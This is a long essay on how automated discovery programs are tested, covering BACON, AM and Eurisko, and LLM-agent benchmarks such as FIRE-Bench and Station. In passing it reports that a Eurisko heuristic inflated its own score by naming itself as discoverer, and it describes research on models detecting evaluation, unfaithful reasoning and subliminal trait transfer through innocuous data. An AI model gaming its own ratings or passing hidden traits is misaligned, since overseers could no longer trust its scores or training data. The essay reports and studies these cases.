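| Angle in water, sine law | 7.5° | 14.9° | 22.1° | 28.9° | 35.2° | 40.6° | 45.0° | 47.8° |

Ptolemy's angles in water increase by 7.5°, then 7.0°, then 6.5°, with each step half a degree smaller than the last. Somebody had evidently smoothed the measurements with an arithmetical rule of the kind that ancient astronomers used for their tables, so the formula $r = 0.825i - 0.0025i^2$ fits all eight values exactly, where $i$ is the angle in air and $r$ the angle in water. A program looking for the best formula in this table would find the quadratic and miss the sine law. Heeffer notes that an early version of BACON.5 could fit polynomials, and so should have found the quadratic.

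Kepler worked from Witelo's medieval version of these tables. He saw that the steps were suspiciously regular and concluded that Witelo had adjusted the measurements. None of BACON's rules could flag data as suspect for being too regular.

Kepler then drew a diagram of light entering water and looked for two lengths in it whose ratio stayed the same at every angle. Heeffer counts eleven hypotheses that Kepler tried and rejected. The right ratio was in the diagram, but he overlooked it. Willebrord Snell and René Descartes both read his book and found the law within about 25 years. In Heeffer's view, the real discovery was Kepler's idea that some such ratio must be constant, and BACON's developers built that idea into the table.

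Trying one ratio after another is still a kind of search, similar to what BACON does. Heeffer accepts this and agrees with Simon that discovery is a form of problem solving, but objects to the claim that the search starts from data alone.

Heeffer's case is weaker for Kepler's third law. BACON.3 used realistic distances, which differ from Kepler's by 0.3% at most. Instead of periods, it was given the planets' angular positions as seen from the Sun, and Heeffer objects that Kepler's book contains no such table. But periods are easy to calculate from these positions. The Earth moves 0.986° a day, for example, so its period is $360/0.986 \approx 365$ days. More importantly, nobody has observed the planets from the Sun, so calculating the angles requires a model in which the planets go round it. Kepler had such a model, so the data were not anachronistic, but preparing them depended on an earlier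 discovery.

Heeffer also shows that another formula fits the three imaginary planets:

$$P = \frac{11}{60}D^2 + \frac{17}{12}D - \frac{6}{10}$$

The quadratic gives periods of 1, 8 and 27, as required. Heeffer considers it simpler than Kepler's law and infers that BACON's designers set up its rules to find the law they wanted. That doesn't follow, because a quadratic with three adjustable coefficients can fit any three planets at different distances, so the fit means very little, while $D^3/P^2 = k$ has only one adjustable constant. A fourth planet would have settled the matter, since at a distance of 16 Kepler's law gives a period of 64 and the quadratic gives 69. The example does show that three invented planets are far too few to single out a law.

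How Kepler found the law is uncertain. He had the data for seventeen years, thought of the relation on 8 March 1618, rejected it after a miscalculation and returned to it on 15 May. Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983), in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, call the law "a product of pure Baconian induction". Heeffer thinks Kepler started from mathematical harmonies and looked for observations to match, as he did elsewhere in the same book. This is plausible, but Heeffer also says nobody knows exactly how Kepler came to the idea, so the conclusion that induction from data "not at all fits" the case is too strong.

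### The case for BACON

Simon and his colleagues wanted to explain how discovery works. In their view, people who attribute it to "incubation" or "intuition" are saying only that the process is hidden from the person doing it. They proposed that creative thinking uses the same processes as ordinary problem solving, in which people search through possible solutions guided by rules of thumb. They would write those processes as a program and see whether they were sufficient to solve a historical problem.

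Bradshaw and colleagues state that BACON models only one part of science, inducing laws from data, and leaves out gathering the data and inventing the instruments. The team's 1987 book guessed that scientists spend between 1 and 10 percent of their time on this part, and Heeffer thinks even 1 percent is too high. If BACON is a model of this one activity, the team can reasonably supply what the other activities would have produced.

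Scientists do sometimes receive data in this form. In 1884 Johann Balmer, a Swiss geometry teacher, went to a physics lecture that mentioned the four known wavelengths in the spectrum of hydrogen. He worked out a formula from those four numbers, and it correctly predicted further lines. Niels Bohr explained why it worked some thirty years later. Other people had chosen and made the measurements, yet nobody denies that Balmer made a discovery. His case is the best reply to Chalmers and colleagues, because it shows that finding a formula in a prepared table can be a real contribution.

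It doesn't fully answer them. Simon and his colleagues themselves thought that creative work differs from other problem solving because its problems are vaguer and the people working on them are more persistent. BACON starts with a two-column table, which isn't a vague problem, and checking ten possible relations takes little persistence.

Simon also tested the idea on people. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), which he wrote with Yulin Qin, describes an experiment in which fourteen people looked for a law in data on the distances and periods of the planets. The columns had no labels, and nobody told the subjects where the data came from. Four of the fourteen found Kepler's law, and a fifth came very close.

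Without labels, the subjects had little chance of recognising the problem and recalling the answer, so the result supports Simon's claim that ordinary people can find an important law by ordinary problem solving. It also supports his critics, because if more than a quarter of a small group could find the law in a laboratory, much of what took Kepler seventeen years must have been something else, such as deciding which two quantities to compare. The subjects did not have to decide that, because they were given the data already arranged in the two relevant columns.

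BACON's builders also argue that the program is general. They had debugged the early versions mainly on Kepler's law, Ohm's law and the sine law, and had not built it with Black's law in mind. This would be strong evidence if the program had stayed the same, but the builders kept adding rules between versions, and Bradshaw and colleagues describe BACON.4's derivation of Black's law as incomplete.

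Langley and Zytkow found another way in which the builders had helped. In the reported runs on Black's law, BACON always varied the temperatures before the masses. Suppose it varies a mass first, with 1 unit of water at 20° in one container and a mass $M_2$ of water at 40° in the other. The final temperature is then

$$T_f = \frac{20(1 + 2M_2)}{1 + M_2}$$

BACON's rules can't find this relation, so the program fails. The person who chose the order of the variables had therefore made the law easier to find, perhaps without realising it. FAHRENHEIT avoids this problem by setting aside any variable it can't fit and returning to it later. With six variables, this takes at most 21 attempts, compared with 720 for trying every order.

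Bradshaw and colleagues came close to their critics' position when they considered how Black himself had reasoned. Black distinguished the quantity of heat in a body from its intensity, which a thermometer measures. Bradshaw and colleagues worked out that if BACON started with this distinction and assumed that the total quantity of heat stays the same, it would have hardly any searching left to do. The law would be so obvious that they found it hard to see why able scientists had struggled with it for decades. Presumably those scientists had struggled to arrive at that way of describing heat.

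Langley and Zytkow later conceded that BACON and its successors "do not fare well as detailed historical models", but still defended the programs as proof that a few simple processes can be enough to find such laws. That claim still holds after Heeffer's criticism if it is limited to finding laws from a suitably prepared table.

### The same dispute over later programs

In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009), Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson gave a program recordings of moving objects, including a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic. The program randomly changed a population of formulas, kept the ones that scored best and repeated the process. It found formulas for the energy of these systems, and Schmidt and Lipson said it had no prior knowledge of physics.

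They had to deal with formulas that are constant for uninteresting reasons. For example, $\sin^2\theta + \cos^2\theta$ equals 1 whatever a pendulum does. They therefore scored each formula on whether it predicted how the measured quantities change relative to one another. Take a mass on a spring, with position $x$ and velocity $v$. If some quantity $f(x,v)$ stays constant as the mass moves, small changes in $x$ and $v$ must cancel out:

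$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,dx + \frac{\partial f}{\partial v}\,dv = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dx}{dv} = -\frac{\partial f/\partial v}{\partial f/\partial x}$$

The program calculated the right-hand side from the formula and compared it with the ratio in the recording. A formula that is constant for every $x$ and $v$ has derivatives of zero, so it predicts nothing and gets no credit.

Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer replied in a 2012 comment that the scoring already incorporated Hamilton's equations and Newton's second law. Hamilton's equations describe how a system moves in terms of its energy $H$, position $x$ and momentum $p$:

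$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial x}$$

Dividing the first equation by the second gives the same ratio as before, with momentum in place of velocity. A search that rewards this ratio therefore favors expressions that behave like energy. The choice of measurements also influenced the result. Schmidt and Lipson reported that the program tended to find energy laws when they supplied velocities, and equations of motion when they added accelerations.

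So the program did have some knowledge of physics, but this weakens the case for discovery less than giving BACON the sines did. The scoring rule doesn't contain the energy formula for any particular pendulum, so the program still had to find it. Giving BACON the sines required knowing that the law involved sines, whereas the scoring rule requires only a guess that something is conserved, so someone could use it to study a mechanical system that nobody had analysed.

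Miller and Banerjee's paper contains a more doubtful case. In a year of $n$ days, people enter a room one at a time until two of them share a birthday. The expected number of people is roughly $1.253\sqrt{n}$ plus smaller terms. Miller and Banerjee gave a rebuilt BACON.6 the general form of the answer without its coefficients, and it found a leading coefficient of 1.252. PySR, a modern formula-finding program, received the data and a list of permitted operations, and its error was about 7,000 times larger. Miller and Banerjee present this as a sign of how accurate BACON's methods are, but BACON.6 only had to fit the coefficients, while PySR also had to find the form, which is most of the discovery.

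### What a fair test would need

The charge that BACON worked on unhistorical data is right about the sine law and mostly wrong about BACON.3's run on Kepler's law. A fair test would use the tables people actually had, including their errors and smoothing. The tester would then have to decide what counts as success, because the quadratic is the correct answer for Ptolemy's figures. A program could reach the sine law from them only if it could question the table's accuracy or ask for new measurements. BACON could do neither, and Langley and Zytkow list its inability to choose experiments in response to earlier results among its main weaknesses.

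The complaint about hand-picked variables applies to nearly all of BACON's successes. To meet it, the tester could include everything recorded at the time, or ask someone who doesn't know the law to choose the columns. This would make the task much harder, because going from two columns to twenty raises the number of pairs from one to 190. If a program can try ten relations on each pair, it has 1,900 candidates, and with only six planets some may look constant by chance. Programs can do part of the variable selection themselves. COPER, which Mieczyslaw Kokar developed in the 1980s, used the physical dimensions of the quantities to work out whether a variable was missing. A developer doesn't need this stricter test to claim only that a program can do what Balmer did, which was to find a formula in a prepared table.

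Tuning is harder for outsiders to detect. Miller and Banerjee, following Langley, count a law as found if any combination of the program's settings finds it. This works only when the law is already known, since each combination may produce a different formula. A fair test would fix the program and its settings in advance, run it on laws chosen by other people, and report the failures as well as the successes. Some current tests go further and use invented laws.

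Worrall's standard allows built-in assumptions, such as conservation, if developers could make them without knowing the answer. The developers should state these assumptions, and the test should include cases where they are false, such as a pendulum that loses energy to friction. If the program reports that this pendulum's energy is conserved, the result comes from its built-in assumption.

Qin and Simon's experiment also suggests a simple way to measure how much of the answer the prepared materials give away. The tester can hand the same materials to people who don't know the answer and count how many find it. If four out of fourteen do, a program's success with those materials is some evidence that it can search, but very little evidence that it can decide what to look at.

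## Programs that invented mathematical concepts

BACON searched for formulas among variables people had given it. AM, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote for his 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford University, defined its own concepts. It started with simple ideas about sets, then defined numbers, multiplication and primes. It also proposed a version of Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

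Lenat did not give AM a target result or a table that already contained one. Critics asked whether the starting concepts, the rules and even the programming language had helped AM in less visible ways.

### How AM worked

AM defined concepts, collected examples of them and proposed conjectures, but it couldn't prove anything. Lenat (1979), in *AM article for AI Handbook*, says AM started with 115 concepts, including sets, lists, equality and the composition of two operations. Each concept was a form with 25 fields for things like its definition, examples and generalisations, and most of the fields were empty at the start.

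About 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, told the program how to fill the blanks and what to try next. Three of them, slightly simplified, are:

- If very few examples of X turn up, try to generalise X.
- If some but not most examples of X are also examples of Y, define a new concept for the things that are both.
- If an operation is interesting, look at its inverse.

The rules put tasks such as "fill in examples of primes" on an agenda, along with reasons for doing them. AM used the reasons to calculate each task's priority and always worked on the task with the highest priority. The priority often depended on how interesting the concepts involved were, which AM rated from 0 to 1,000. The rating went up when AM found an unexpected pattern. A typical run took about an hour of computing time and covered about 200 tasks.

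Lenat wrote AM in Lisp, a language in which a program is itself a list that other programs can take apart and change. The definition of each concept was a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. The test for whether two lists are equal, for instance, works roughly like this. Two lists are equal if both are empty, or if

- their first elements are equal, and
- the remainders of the lists are equal.

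Without the first condition, the program tests whether the lists have the same length. Without the second, it tests whether they start with the same element. Both are sensible concepts that AM produced when it generalised equality.

### From sets to primes

*Results* (1976), a chapter of Lenat's thesis, lists the tasks in a run that Lenat considered perhaps AM's best. AM reached prime numbers in five main steps.

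1. **Same size.** AM tested random pairs of objects for equality and found that very few were equal. A rule therefore told it to generalise equality, which led to the concept "same size".
2. **Numbers.** An operation called Canonize looked for a standard form $f$ such that two collections $x$ and $y$ are the same size exactly when $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ are equal. It found one that replaces every element with the symbol T. The results were bags of T's, where a bag is a collection that ignores order but counts repeats. A bag of three T's can stand for the number 3, and the user renamed these bags "Numbers".
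3. **Arithmetic.** AM already had operations on bags, and it now restricted them to bags of T's. Combining a bag of two T's with a bag of three gives a bag of five, which is addition. AM reached multiplication in several ways, including repeated addition.
4. **Divisors.** The inverse of multiplication gives all the ways of writing a number as a product. By merging the factors from all these products into one set, AM obtained the number's divisors.
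5. **Primes.** A rule said to look at extreme cases, so AM looked for numbers with very few divisors. It found none with zero divisors, only the number 1 with one, 24 numbers with two and 11 with three. All 11 were perfect squares, and their square roots all had exactly two divisors. This pattern made AM raise its interest in the numbers with two divisors, which the user renamed "Primes".

AM then looked at the ways of writing a number as a product of primes and found exactly one for each number it tried. It conjectured that this holds for every number, which is the unique factorisation theorem, but it could not prove it. The same rules led AM to try sums of primes instead of products, which led to Goldbach's conjecture.

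AM defined about 200 new concepts, by Lenat's count in *Evaluating AM* (1978). Around 130 were reasonable things to explore, and about two dozen of those were significant. The other sixty or seventy were "real losers". One of them checked whether two things were equal and inserted the answer, true or false, into a set. AM also conjectured that if a product is a perfect square, all its factors are too, which $2 \times 8 = 16$ disproves.

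AM never reached fractions or a formal idea of infinity. Its runs ended when it ran out of memory, but its performance was already declining by then. In his thesis, Lenat attributed the decline to AM's fixed rules, which became less useful as its concepts moved further from sets.

### The discovery that Lenat did not expect

Lenat's *Evaluating AM* warns that if a program's author already knows an idea, the author's heuristics "might unconsciously encode a path" to it. Lenat therefore counted as AM's ultimate discoveries only the ideas that were new to both the author and the user, and he found two.

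One concerned numbers with unusually many divisors. If $d(n)$ is the number of divisors of $n$, AM defined the set of numbers $n$ for which

$$d(m) < d(n) \quad \text{for every } m < n$$

The set starts 1, 2, 4, 6, 12. AM found a regularity in how these numbers factor into primes, and Lenat worked out a small theory about them by hand. It later turned out that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had published the same definition and regularity in 1915.

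This is better evidence for AM than its rediscovery of the primes is. Lenat didn't know the result, and had even thought AM's work on the topic was a waste of time. Still, AM needed few further steps once it had the concept of divisors, because the rule about extreme cases that led to numbers with few divisors also leads naturally to numbers with many.

The other idea applied Goldbach's conjecture to geometry. Any whole-number angle up to 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles with prime sizes (AM counted 0 and 1 as primes here). This follows almost immediately from the conjecture, because every odd number is next to an even one.

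### Ritchie and Hanna's critique

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as an example of a wider problem in AI research. People built impressive programs without clearly stating the ideas that made them work, so others could not build on the results. They argued that Lenat's written account did not match the program, and that key steps depended on heuristics that were either very specific or not described in the thesis. A reader therefore couldn't tell what had produced the discoveries.

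Lenat's own documents support much of this. The thesis presents the heuristics as separate rules attached to concepts, but *Evaluating AM* says many of them were "interwoven with each other into large program pieces". *Results* says AM received no help from the user in its best run, yet the task list shows the program prompting the user for better ways to calculate square roots, factorisations and divisors. This help contradicts the description, although it only made existing operations faster and didn't give AM any concepts.

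The record of Goldbach's conjecture is also unclear. According to the task list, AM found that every even number is a sum of primes, and the user renamed this "Goldbach's conjecture". That statement is trivial, because any even number is a sum of 2s. Goldbach's conjecture is hard because it allows only two primes. A later note in the list mentions sums of two primes, so AM may have had this restriction and the summary may have left it out. Otherwise, the user supplied the interesting part of the conjecture by naming it.

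Haase (1987) partly rebuilt AM and, in *Discovery Systems*, examined its step from bags to numbers. Haase found that AM used Canonize only once, for this step. Canonize could recognise only a few predefined ways of grouping lists, and a bag of T's had no internal structure for it to work on again. Haase also pointed out that AM had produced bags with some useful properties, and that it was Lenat who connected them with the idea of number by naming them.

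Lenat had written that it was "not considered fair" to add guidance that could help in only one situation. Canonize has a general definition, so it may not break this rule in principle. But AM used it for only one purpose, and all of AM's work in number theory depended on it.

### Lenat and Brown's reply

Lenat and Brown replied in the same issue of the journal with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. Lenat agreed with the general complaint about how AI researchers reported their work, and accepted that the program combined some rules that the thesis printed separately. But the more important part of the reply was a new explanation of AM's success.

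The thesis had given most of the credit to the heuristics, but Lenat and Brown now gave much of it to the representation. AM made new concepts by changing and combining short pieces of Lisp, and because Lisp is closely related to mathematics, the results were often meaningful. *EURISKO* gives the example of a program that tests whether something is a set of sets. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout makes it test for a list of lists, which is also a reasonable concept. Seen this way, Lenat wrote, "it appears much more like a fluke that AM worked."

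Short definitions matter because the number of possible expressions grows fast with length. With ten building blocks, for example, there are 1,000 expressions of length three and 10 billion of length ten. If the useful concepts have short definitions, a program can find them without knowing much about the subject. Once AM's definitions had grown from a couple of lines to half a page, fewer of its changes produced anything useful.

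This help is subtler than what BACON got from its table of sines. Nobody needs to know about primes to choose Lisp, and AI researchers used it for all sorts of programs. Worrall's standard is whether the builder needed the result to build the program, so the choice of Lisp does not count against AM. But AM's method worked in a field where small changes to short programs often produce good concepts, so its success is little evidence that the method would work in fields where they do not.

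The choice of starting concepts is more suspicious. Lenat later attached little significance to AM's discovery of arithmetic, because the program already had bags, which are a natural way to represent numbers. Somebody who had never heard of numbers might not have thought to include bags.

Lenat drew a lesson that applies to any rediscovery test. In an old field, people have already worked out a good representation along with the results. A program's builders will probably use that representation, which makes discovery much easier and gives a misleading picture of how it works. Lenat therefore advised researchers to avoid well-developed fields, even if they only wanted to study discovery. In an extreme case from *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983), a program that can experiment only on a simulator of Newtonian physics can do no more than rediscover Newton's physics, however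 good it is.

### Why the method failed on heuristics

AM had stopped because it couldn't produce new heuristics, the rules it used to improve concepts. In 1976 Lenat started its successor, Eurisko, on the idea that a program could treat each heuristic as another concept and use its heuristics to improve one another.

"Time after time, the results were terrible," Lenat wrote of the early attempts. Each heuristic had a condition and an action, and either could be more than a page of Lisp. A small change to a page of code usually breaks it, and a change that leaves it working may still be pointless. In one case, Eurisko replaced "and" with "or" in a rule's first check for whether it might be relevant. The new rule passed this check much more often but was relevant no more often than before.

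Lenat and colleagues gradually split the conditions and actions into many small parts, each with a definite purpose, such as printing a message or defining a new concept. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the old operators began to produce useful heuristics. This supports the new explanation of AM, since the operators stayed much the same while the representation changed. But Lenat also changed many other things about the program during the six years this work took, so the improvement can't be confidently attributed to the representation alone.

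### Eurisko's fleets

Eurisko's best-known success came in a tournament of the war game Traveller, in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. The game's rules filled more than a hundred pages. Lenat added 146 concepts about the game by hand and gave the program a conventional starting fleet of about 20 large ships. Eurisko changed the designs, simulated battles between them and tried to extract rules from the results.

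Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. A typical opponent had about 20 large ships. In the first exchange of fire Eurisko might lose 15 ships and the opponent 5, which would leave Eurisko with 81 and the opponent with about 15. The fleet also included a tiny ship that almost nothing could hit, which would have allowed Eurisko to avoid defeat while it repaired the others. Eurisko won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982 with a fleet of fast, unarmoured ships.

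No one connected with the program had played the game before the first tournament, so they had no winning design to build into it. An independent opponent also decided the outcome. In these respects the tournament was a much better test of discovery than AM's work in number theory. Eurisko mostly found loopholes. For example, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed only 99, and the first hit still left enough crew. Lenat acknowledged that these discoveries might be of little use to a real navy, but the goal was to win the game.

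It is less clear how much of this Eurisko did by itself. The program used 1,300 hours of computing time, and after about every 12 of those hours Lenat reviewed the results, deleted heuristics that looked wrong and rewarded good ones. Lenat claimed about 60% of the credit for the win, gave Eurisko the rest, and said that neither could have won alone. The split is only an estimate, because Lenat did not report a run without these interventions.

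Eurisko's own ratings could not settle the question either. One heuristic earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Lenat had to move part of the code where the program could not change it to stop this kind of cheating.

Eurisko repeated many of AM's mathematical results with 50 heuristics that did most of what AM's 243 had done. This suggests that AM did not need hundreds of specially fitted rules, although Lenat and two colleagues wrote the 50 after seeing what AM could do. Eurisko found no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory.

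### Three ways to test the explanations

The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, counts three explanations that Lenat had given for the success or limits of AM and Eurisko. In his thesis Lenat pointed to the heuristics, in his work with Brown to the match between Lisp and mathematics, and in a 1987 paper with Edward Feigenbaum to the amount of common knowledge that a program needs. Nobody had tested any of these explanations rigorously, so more than ten years later researchers still did not understand why AM had worked, which Dietterich called a "methodological failure".

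Dietterich hypothesised that AM's methods for making new concepts, such as inverting or repeating an operation, produce so many interesting concepts that even a brute-force search would find them. If he was right, neither the heuristics nor Lisp mattered much, and AM in fact rarely rewrote the inside of a definition. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, had already applied a set of such methods by brute force and found addition, multiplication, square roots, exponentiation and other functions. Dietterich's list of Shen's results does not include primes or unique factorisation, so AM's heuristics may still have helped it choose what to study once it had arithmetic.

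**Removing heuristics.** If the rules explain AM's success, the program should miss discoveries when they are removed. Lenat decided against testing this systematically, partly because there were far too many combinations of rules to remove. But removing one rule at a time would have taken only about 250 runs of an hour or two each, or 250 to 500 hours of computing, compared with about 500 for the whole project. A bigger obstacle was that many of the rules were tangled together in the code. Lenat also noted that some rules had been added to fix a specific problem and that AM had never used some others, which such a test would have exposed.

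Lenat did try some related changes. *Results* reports what happened:

| Change to AM | Effect |
|---|---|
| Every starting concept gets the same interest score | Mostly the same discoveries in the same order, about three times slower |
| Random choice among the top 20 tasks | About three times slower |
| Random choice from the whole agenda, with equal starting scores and no task discarded | At least about a hundred times slower |
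| Equality removed from the starting concepts | AM never found numbers |

So the exact scores didn't matter much, but having some way to rank the tasks did. The heuristics still proposed the tasks after these changes, so the results can't show whether the heuristics were necessary. The last row shows how much one starting concept could matter, because without equality AM spent its time on boring variations of lists and sets.

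If Lisp was responsible for AM's success, AM should do much worse with the same rules and starting concepts in a language where common mathematical ideas take long definitions. If Dietterich was right, changing the language should make little difference. Shen's result favours Dietterich for basic arithmetic, because Shen's operations never inspected the definitions of the starting concepts.

Haase proposed a more specific change. A discovery program can keep going only if it can use its new concepts to make further ones, and Canonize did not meet this requirement. In CYRANO, the successor to AM that Haase was building, the corresponding operation would define each number as a class, such as the class of all lists with five elements. CYRANO should then be able to group those classes again, and perhaps reach fractions, but it had not yet got that far when Haase wrote.

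Lenat once tried AM in a new domain, geometry, by adding points, lines, angles, triangles and tests for their equality, but no new heuristics. AM found congruent and similar triangles, which is some evidence that its heuristics were general. However, Lenat had chosen the new concepts, and AM again made progress by generalising equality, as it had with sets. The test would have been stronger if someone else had chosen the field and its starting concepts.

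Eurisko's fleet game was a new domain with no known answer, but it lacked a comparison that would separate Eurisko's contribution from Lenat's. A researcher could have run the same simulations with random changes to the fleets, with Lenat still pruning the results every 12 hours. If the resulting fleet had also won, the credit would belong to the simulator and Lenat, not to Eurisko's heuristics. Lenat did report one comparison of this kind, in a simulation of biological evolution. The simulated animals hardly improved when their mutations were random, but improved quickly when Eurisko's heuristics guided them.

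## Benchmarks that withhold a published finding

Lenat chose AM's starting concepts, wrote its heuristics and decided which of its products mattered. Researchers who test language-model agents can avoid most of that involvement by taking a result from a published paper and giving the question it answers to a general-purpose agent not designed around that paper. But the agent's underlying model may have been trained on the paper, which was not a concern with AM.

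### How FIRE-Bench turns a paper into a task

Wang and colleagues built the core of FIRE-Bench from 30 papers about how language models behave. Some bear directly on alignment. One found that models often detect when they are being evaluated, and another found that a model's written reasoning can leave out what led to its answer.

A language model, GPT-5 Pro, reads each paper and arranges its argument as a tree. The paper's overall question is at the root, with narrower questions below it. The leaves are individual experiments, each with a dataset, a method, a measure of success and a result from one of the paper's figures or tables. Wang and colleagues choose the leaf behind a main result and give the agent the question one level above it, along with the leaf's dataset and measure of success. They withhold the experiment's design and result. If the agent received the whole leaf, it would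 only have to replicate an experiment that was already specified.

One task comes from *Lost in the Middle*, a well-known paper on how models use long inputs. A model answers a question from a set of documents, only some of which are relevant. The testers ask the agent how the model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears. The published answer is a U-shaped curve, in which accuracy is highest when that information comes first or last and lowest when it is in the middle.

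GPT-5.2 scores the agent by splitting both the agent's conclusion and the paper's account of the result into single claims, then checking which of the agent's claims follow from the paper's. Suppose the paper's account contains three claims: accuracy is high at the start, high at the end and lowest in the middle. An agent that tries only the first few positions might report that accuracy is high at the start and keeps falling from there. One of its two claims is right, and it has found one of the paper's three, so its $F_1$ score is 0.4, or 40 on the 100-point scale that Wang and colleagues use. They compared the automatic scoring with human judgement on a third of the reference cases, and the two agreed well ($F_1$ of 0.89).

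### Scores, variance and missing controls

Wang and colleagues ran each agent three times on every task, mostly in August 2025. Newer models would probably do better.

| Agent | Model | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.1 | 48.3 | 46.7 ± 23.4 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 44.8 | 49.0 | 41.9 ± 25.4 |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 41.7 | 41.4 | 37.9 ± 23.0 |
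| OpenHands | o4-mini | 36.8 | 36.6 | 31.9 ± 17.6 |

No agent averaged 50 overall, and the same agent often got very different scores on the same task. On the paper about models that can detect when they are being evaluated, Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which two scores of 100 and one of zero would give. If runs varied this much on an open question, a laboratory would have three conflicting reports and no known answer to check them against.

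The agents did best when the question largely determined the experiment. The highest score on *Lost in the Middle* was 91.7, since the obvious way to answer its question is to vary the document's position and measure accuracy.

The four agents did much worse when they had to design a control. One target paper measured racial bias in medical predictions by removing every indication of race from patients' notes, adding a single racial label to otherwise identical notes, and comparing the predictions. All four agents added labels without first removing the other demographic clues, so they could not isolate the label's effect. Claude Code and the GPT-5 version of OpenHands scored zero in every run, and no agent averaged above 34.2.

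Wang and colleagues traced each wrong or missing claim to a stage of the work. They had a language model propose a cause for each one, then checked its proposals themselves. Most errors came from planning the experiment or drawing conclusions from it, and fewer came from writing or running the code. This is a bad sign for discovery in particular. Bad code often crashes, but an experiment without a proper control still produces a number that looks sound, and on an open question there is no published result to check it against.

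### Three papers in the Station study

Du and Chung used newer models and ran them for far longer. Their system, Station, simulates a research community of six agents, three running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. The agents choose their own directions, run experiments, exchange messages and publish papers in an internal archive. A run lasts 300 rounds, without web access. Another agent then turns the archive into a report of about 8,000 words.

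Du and Chung added two mechanisms to stop agents from abandoning hard questions. A Supervisor agent makes every other agent stick with its chosen direction for at least 60 rounds, but may not suggest directions itself. Every 50 rounds, each agent must also review its own work as if it were an outside expert, a step called Meta Reflection.

The targets were three papers from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Du and Chung compared Station with Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one OpenAI agent delegates work to others, and with AI Scientist-v2, an open-source system that explores a branching tree of experiments. They ran AI Scientist-v2 with three models, so its results are ranges.

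| Target paper | Findings | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a puzzle-playing network | 11 | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Low-rank structure in language-model outputs | 12 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory in recurrent networks | 10 | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

GPT-5.5 graded the reports. As a check, one of the planning paper's authors graded six of them without knowing which system had written each one, and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 64 of 66 judgements.

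The planning paper studied a neural network that had learned by trial and error to push boxes onto targets. The paper used probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a concept from a network's internal activity, and found that the network represents its future moves. Altering those representations changed the network's plan. Station recovered 99.1% of the findings about what probes can read, but only 63.9% of those about how the plans form and 60.5% of those about altering them. It missed the finding that the network plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

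The low-rank paper showed that one can approximate a language model's outputs for one text by combining its outputs for other texts, and that the same combination works for different continuations. Station recovered all of the findings showing that this structure exists and 92.6% of those about reusing the combinations, but only 18.5% of those about using them to predict or generate text. On the third paper, it recovered only 7.4% of the results on how nonlinear networks abruptly forget outdated information.

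The agents were therefore good at showing that a pattern exists and much worse at explaining it or using it to change something. Du and Chung attribute this partly to the streetlight effect, the tendency to study what is easy to study. More time made little difference. Station recovered 61.2% of the findings in the first 100 rounds and only another 1.5 percentage points in the remaining 200.

Removing both the Supervisor and Meta Reflection lowered recovery on the planning task from 75.8% to 57.9%, with the largest drop for findings about altering plans. Agents also changed direction sooner, after an average of 55.5 rounds instead of 67. The reduced version still recovered about three times as much as the best competing system, so most of Station's lead must come from something else, possibly the mixture of models, the shared archive or the freedom to pursue several directions at once. Du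 and Chung gave the other systems at least as much experiment time, but did not test these explanations separately.

Chung, one of the builders, also co-wrote the planning paper and so knew its finding very well. This matters less than it did for BACON. The instructions that Du and Chung published for the Supervisor and Meta Reflection contain general research advice and nothing about the puzzle game, and Station did nearly as well on the low-rank paper, which neither of them wrote. But Station scored highest on the planning task, and Du and Chung tested the two mechanisms only on that task.

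### Two questions without a hidden paper

Du and Chung also gave Station two questions for which they had chosen no target paper. One was about subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. If a model that prefers cats generates lists of numbers, a second model trained on those numbers may start to prefer cats too. This is a concern for alignment because a developer who inspected the numbers would see nothing wrong.

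The agents trained the second model with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only small matrices added to the model. A setting called the rank controls the matrices' capacity. The agents found that transfer of the trait rose with rank and then fell, and that a few directions in the early layers accounted for most of the trait. Todd Nief and colleagues had reported both results in a paper released after the agents' knowledge cutoffs.

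The agents then went beyond that paper. Transfer had failed at rank 128, and they restored it by training only the early layers. Du and Chung repeated this with five animals, and it worked for all of them, though to very different degrees. Training only the early layers instead of all layers raised the preference for eagles from 3% to 65%, but raised the preference for dragonflies only from 1% to 5%.

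Lawrence Feng later showed that the rise and fall with rank disappears with enough data and a learning rate tuned separately for each rank. So the agents and Nief's team had apparently both found a pattern that depends on the training settings. The agents would have received full marks for it on a rediscovery test built on Nief's paper. The repair at rank 128 may also be one of several ways to fix a badly tuned run, and Du and Chung say the interaction between these settings still needs study.

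The other question was about vision-language models, which answer questions about images and sometimes describe things that are not there. The agents found that halving the output of one component in the last two layers, while the model reads its prompt, reduced these errors and raised correct answers from 28 to 35 out of 40. The idea closely matches another paper released after the cutoffs. When Du and Chung tried the idea on 1,000 different examples, the same model improved only from 88.4% to 89.2%, though another model gained 12.7 percentage points.

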